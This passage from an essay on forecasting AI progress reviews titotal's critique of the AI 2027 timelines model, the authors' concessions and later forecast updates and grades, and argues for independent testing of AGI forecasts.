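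3. It added a few months for the AI to become cheap enough.
4. It then shortened the wait, because AI would speed up AI research.

The program repeated this many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, which produced a range of dates.

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred a longer version. They started with the date when AI would match the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, then extended the time horizon and added time for five further gaps between test performance and real work. The results depended heavily on judgement. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the same model, expected the wait for superhuman coders to be about three times as long as the other forecasters expected.

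### What a critic found in the code

Eleven weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, a computational physicist who writes as titotal posted *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The strongest objection was to the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one takes 90 percent as long as the one before, an endless series of doublings takes 4.5/(1 − 0.9), or 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. Modis's exponential for milestones likewise fitted an endless series into a finite time.

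The table shows how long each curve takes to go from 15 minutes to a target, counting 2,000 working hours a year and leaving out the adjustments in steps 3 and 4.

| Target time horizon | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 10,000 years | 118 months | 42 months |

On the accelerating curve, reaching a target a thousand times as long as Lifland's takes only five more months. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median was 2035. The forecasters had not explained why they chose 10 percent, which they used in every simulation.

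One of their arguments for acceleration weakens the case for it. They noted that companies had begun to release models sooner after finishing them, but shrinking delays bring the release dates closer together and make progress look faster than it was.

Titotal also ran the model backwards. The model's formula for how much AI helps research implied that progress in 2025 was 66 percent faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up progress in algorithms by 3 to 30 percent.

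In the longer version, the authors described fitting an S-curve to RE-Bench scores, but the program used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves instead of the fit. A graph the authors had shared widely as their forecast did not come from the model.

Finally, titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable constants, to METR's eleven measurements. The curves matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 one reached infinity while the other gave a time horizon of a few months.

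The critique also contained a mistake. Titotal claimed that the forecast's write-up omitted the chosen RE-Bench dates, then found them in a table and apologised.

### What the authors conceded

Lifland had checked the critique for factual errors before titotal posted it. He and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 reward and replied under the critique. They admitted that the graph did not represent the model well, dropped the argument about release delays, and agreed to explain that even their "exponential" forecast accelerates once AI helps with research.

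The forecasters kept the accelerating curve. They thought going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks was probably much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. Titotal answered that the curve would take AI from 1,000-year to 10,000-year tasks in about five weeks, too short a time for much change in computing power, data or staff. This is a strong objection to the far end of the curve, but it matters less for Jurkovic's target of 1.5 months, where the two curves differ by 16 months.

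Lifland and Kokotajlo also argued that a forecast should include every important influence, even those without good data. They called their model the "least bad" available. An updated version, which Lifland had made before the critique appeared, gave median dates of 2029 and 2030 but still gave a chance of about 25 to 40 percent that superhuman coders would arrive by the end of 2027.

Another reader suspected the authors had adjusted the technical details to support their intuitions. Lifland replied that he had tried not to, but had probably done so to some extent. He hesitated to add a prominent warning about the guesswork because he feared many readers would dismiss the forecast as useless.

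Some readers thought titotal's critique went too far. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed its substance but objected that titotal demanded too close a match between the model and past data. A model can be useful without matching all past data, but in June 2025 that data offered almost the only test of the AI 2027 model.

### New dates and grades

The forecasters' dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. The table combines medians from several of their updates, including AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" could replace the company's human researchers as well.

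| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) based the August dates on three methods, which used time horizons, company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. They found it somewhat encouraging that the methods gave similar dates.

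They were surprised within three months. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's help alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of that much help by November at less than 4 percent. Their three methods had agreed with each other despite a large error, as had physicists' experiments to measure the speed of light.

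In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their original scenario and found that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

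By August 2026 the authors put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. They had also dropped some old predictions from the comparison, including the test scores for mid-2025, which may partly explain the rise. They admitted clear misses, such as the prediction that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort. By November they calculated that AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

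The faulty graph made a large difference to the grades. According to the AI Futures Project, time horizons had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical model run that produced a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph. So the same measurements put AI progress either on schedule or about a third slower than forecast. They also show that a poorly justified model can forecast well for a year, though this is no evidence that the time horizon will rise to infinity.

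A separate website, *AI 2027 Tracker*, follows the same predictions. Its creator, who has no connection with the authors, uses AI agents to gather evidence but personally approves each change to a prediction's status. The site uses the authors' own grades as one reference point, so its verdicts are not fully independent.

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress, the opposite mistake from *AI 2027*. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had all expected it to be slower. Titotal had shown that the reasoning behind the *AI 2027* model was weak, but this weakness is not evidence for a late date.

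### Journal review and open criticism

Titotal openly criticized the *AI 2027* model within eleven weeks. Journal publication took longer for the survey that Grace and colleagues conducted in October 2023, which appeared in October 2025, though they posted a preprint in the meantime. A two-year wait would have delayed the *AI 2027* model until April 2027.

Access to the code mattered even more than speed, because nobody could have discovered from the write-up alone that the program did not use the RE-Bench fit. Readers could not repeat Modis's test of the GDP curves because he had not stated the errors he assumed. Open data also allowed AI Impacts to find Armstrong and Sotala's mistake about experts, but that correction came four years after the paper.

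A journal editor can choose reviewers with the right expertise. Titotal knew how to build computer models but was not an AI expert, so he said little about the five gaps, which made up more than half of the wait in the longer version. Having many readers does not guarantee a careful check either. Hundreds of people reviewed *AI 2027* before publication, according to its authors, although some saw only parts of it. One reader, who wrote *The practical value of flawed models*, had run the code and distrusted the accelerating curve, but missed many of the problems that titotal found.

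Checking code line by line takes a long time, and few people will do it unpaid. Titotal had planned to ignore *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail, but changed his mind when it kept spreading. An equally flawed forecast that few people read might never be checked this way. Even for *AI 2027*, titotal examined only the timelines model, one of five appendices. Other problems took longer to find. Until 2026, the forecasters' later model of how fast AI would improve after automating coding left out the time needed to retrain AI systems with new algorithms, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

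Online critics cannot force forecasters to answer them. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered many of titotal's points, but said they would probably never get to the section on AI's help with research, since it mostly concerned an old version of the model. A journal editor could have refused to publish until they explained why the formula contradicted Jurkovic's estimate. But journal editors have little power over work already in print, and none over a popular book such as Kurzweil's.

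### Independent testing

Sarma and colleagues want more regular checks than either kind of review provides. They found that influential models of AI progress lack independent validation, and recommended scrutiny like that in climate modelling and economic forecasting. Independent teams would challenge a model's main assumptions, measure how much each one affects the result, and keep comparing its predictions with events. Several institutions would share the work so that it would not depend on one organisation's funding or interest.

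In climate science, dozens of research groups run the same experiments on their own models, which shows where the models' results differ. Forecasts of AGI come from far fewer people. Cotra wrote the biological anchors report alone, and three people wrote the August update to the *AI 2027* forecasts. Economists publish new forecasts of growth and inflation every few months and can soon check them against results. Nobody can yet check forecasts of AGI's arrival this way, but independent teams could regularly make and check forecasts of time horizons and the amount of AI research that machines carry out.

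Independence is hard to achieve in such a small field. Sarma and colleagues say that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Yet language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generated most of the first draft of their study, while people directed, checked and revised the work. Sarma and colleagues also thank Cotra, Kokotajlo and Narayanan for feedback, although all three have published prominent forecasts or arguments about the future of AI. Their comments probably improved the study, but readers will need another source for an outside opinion on those forecasts.
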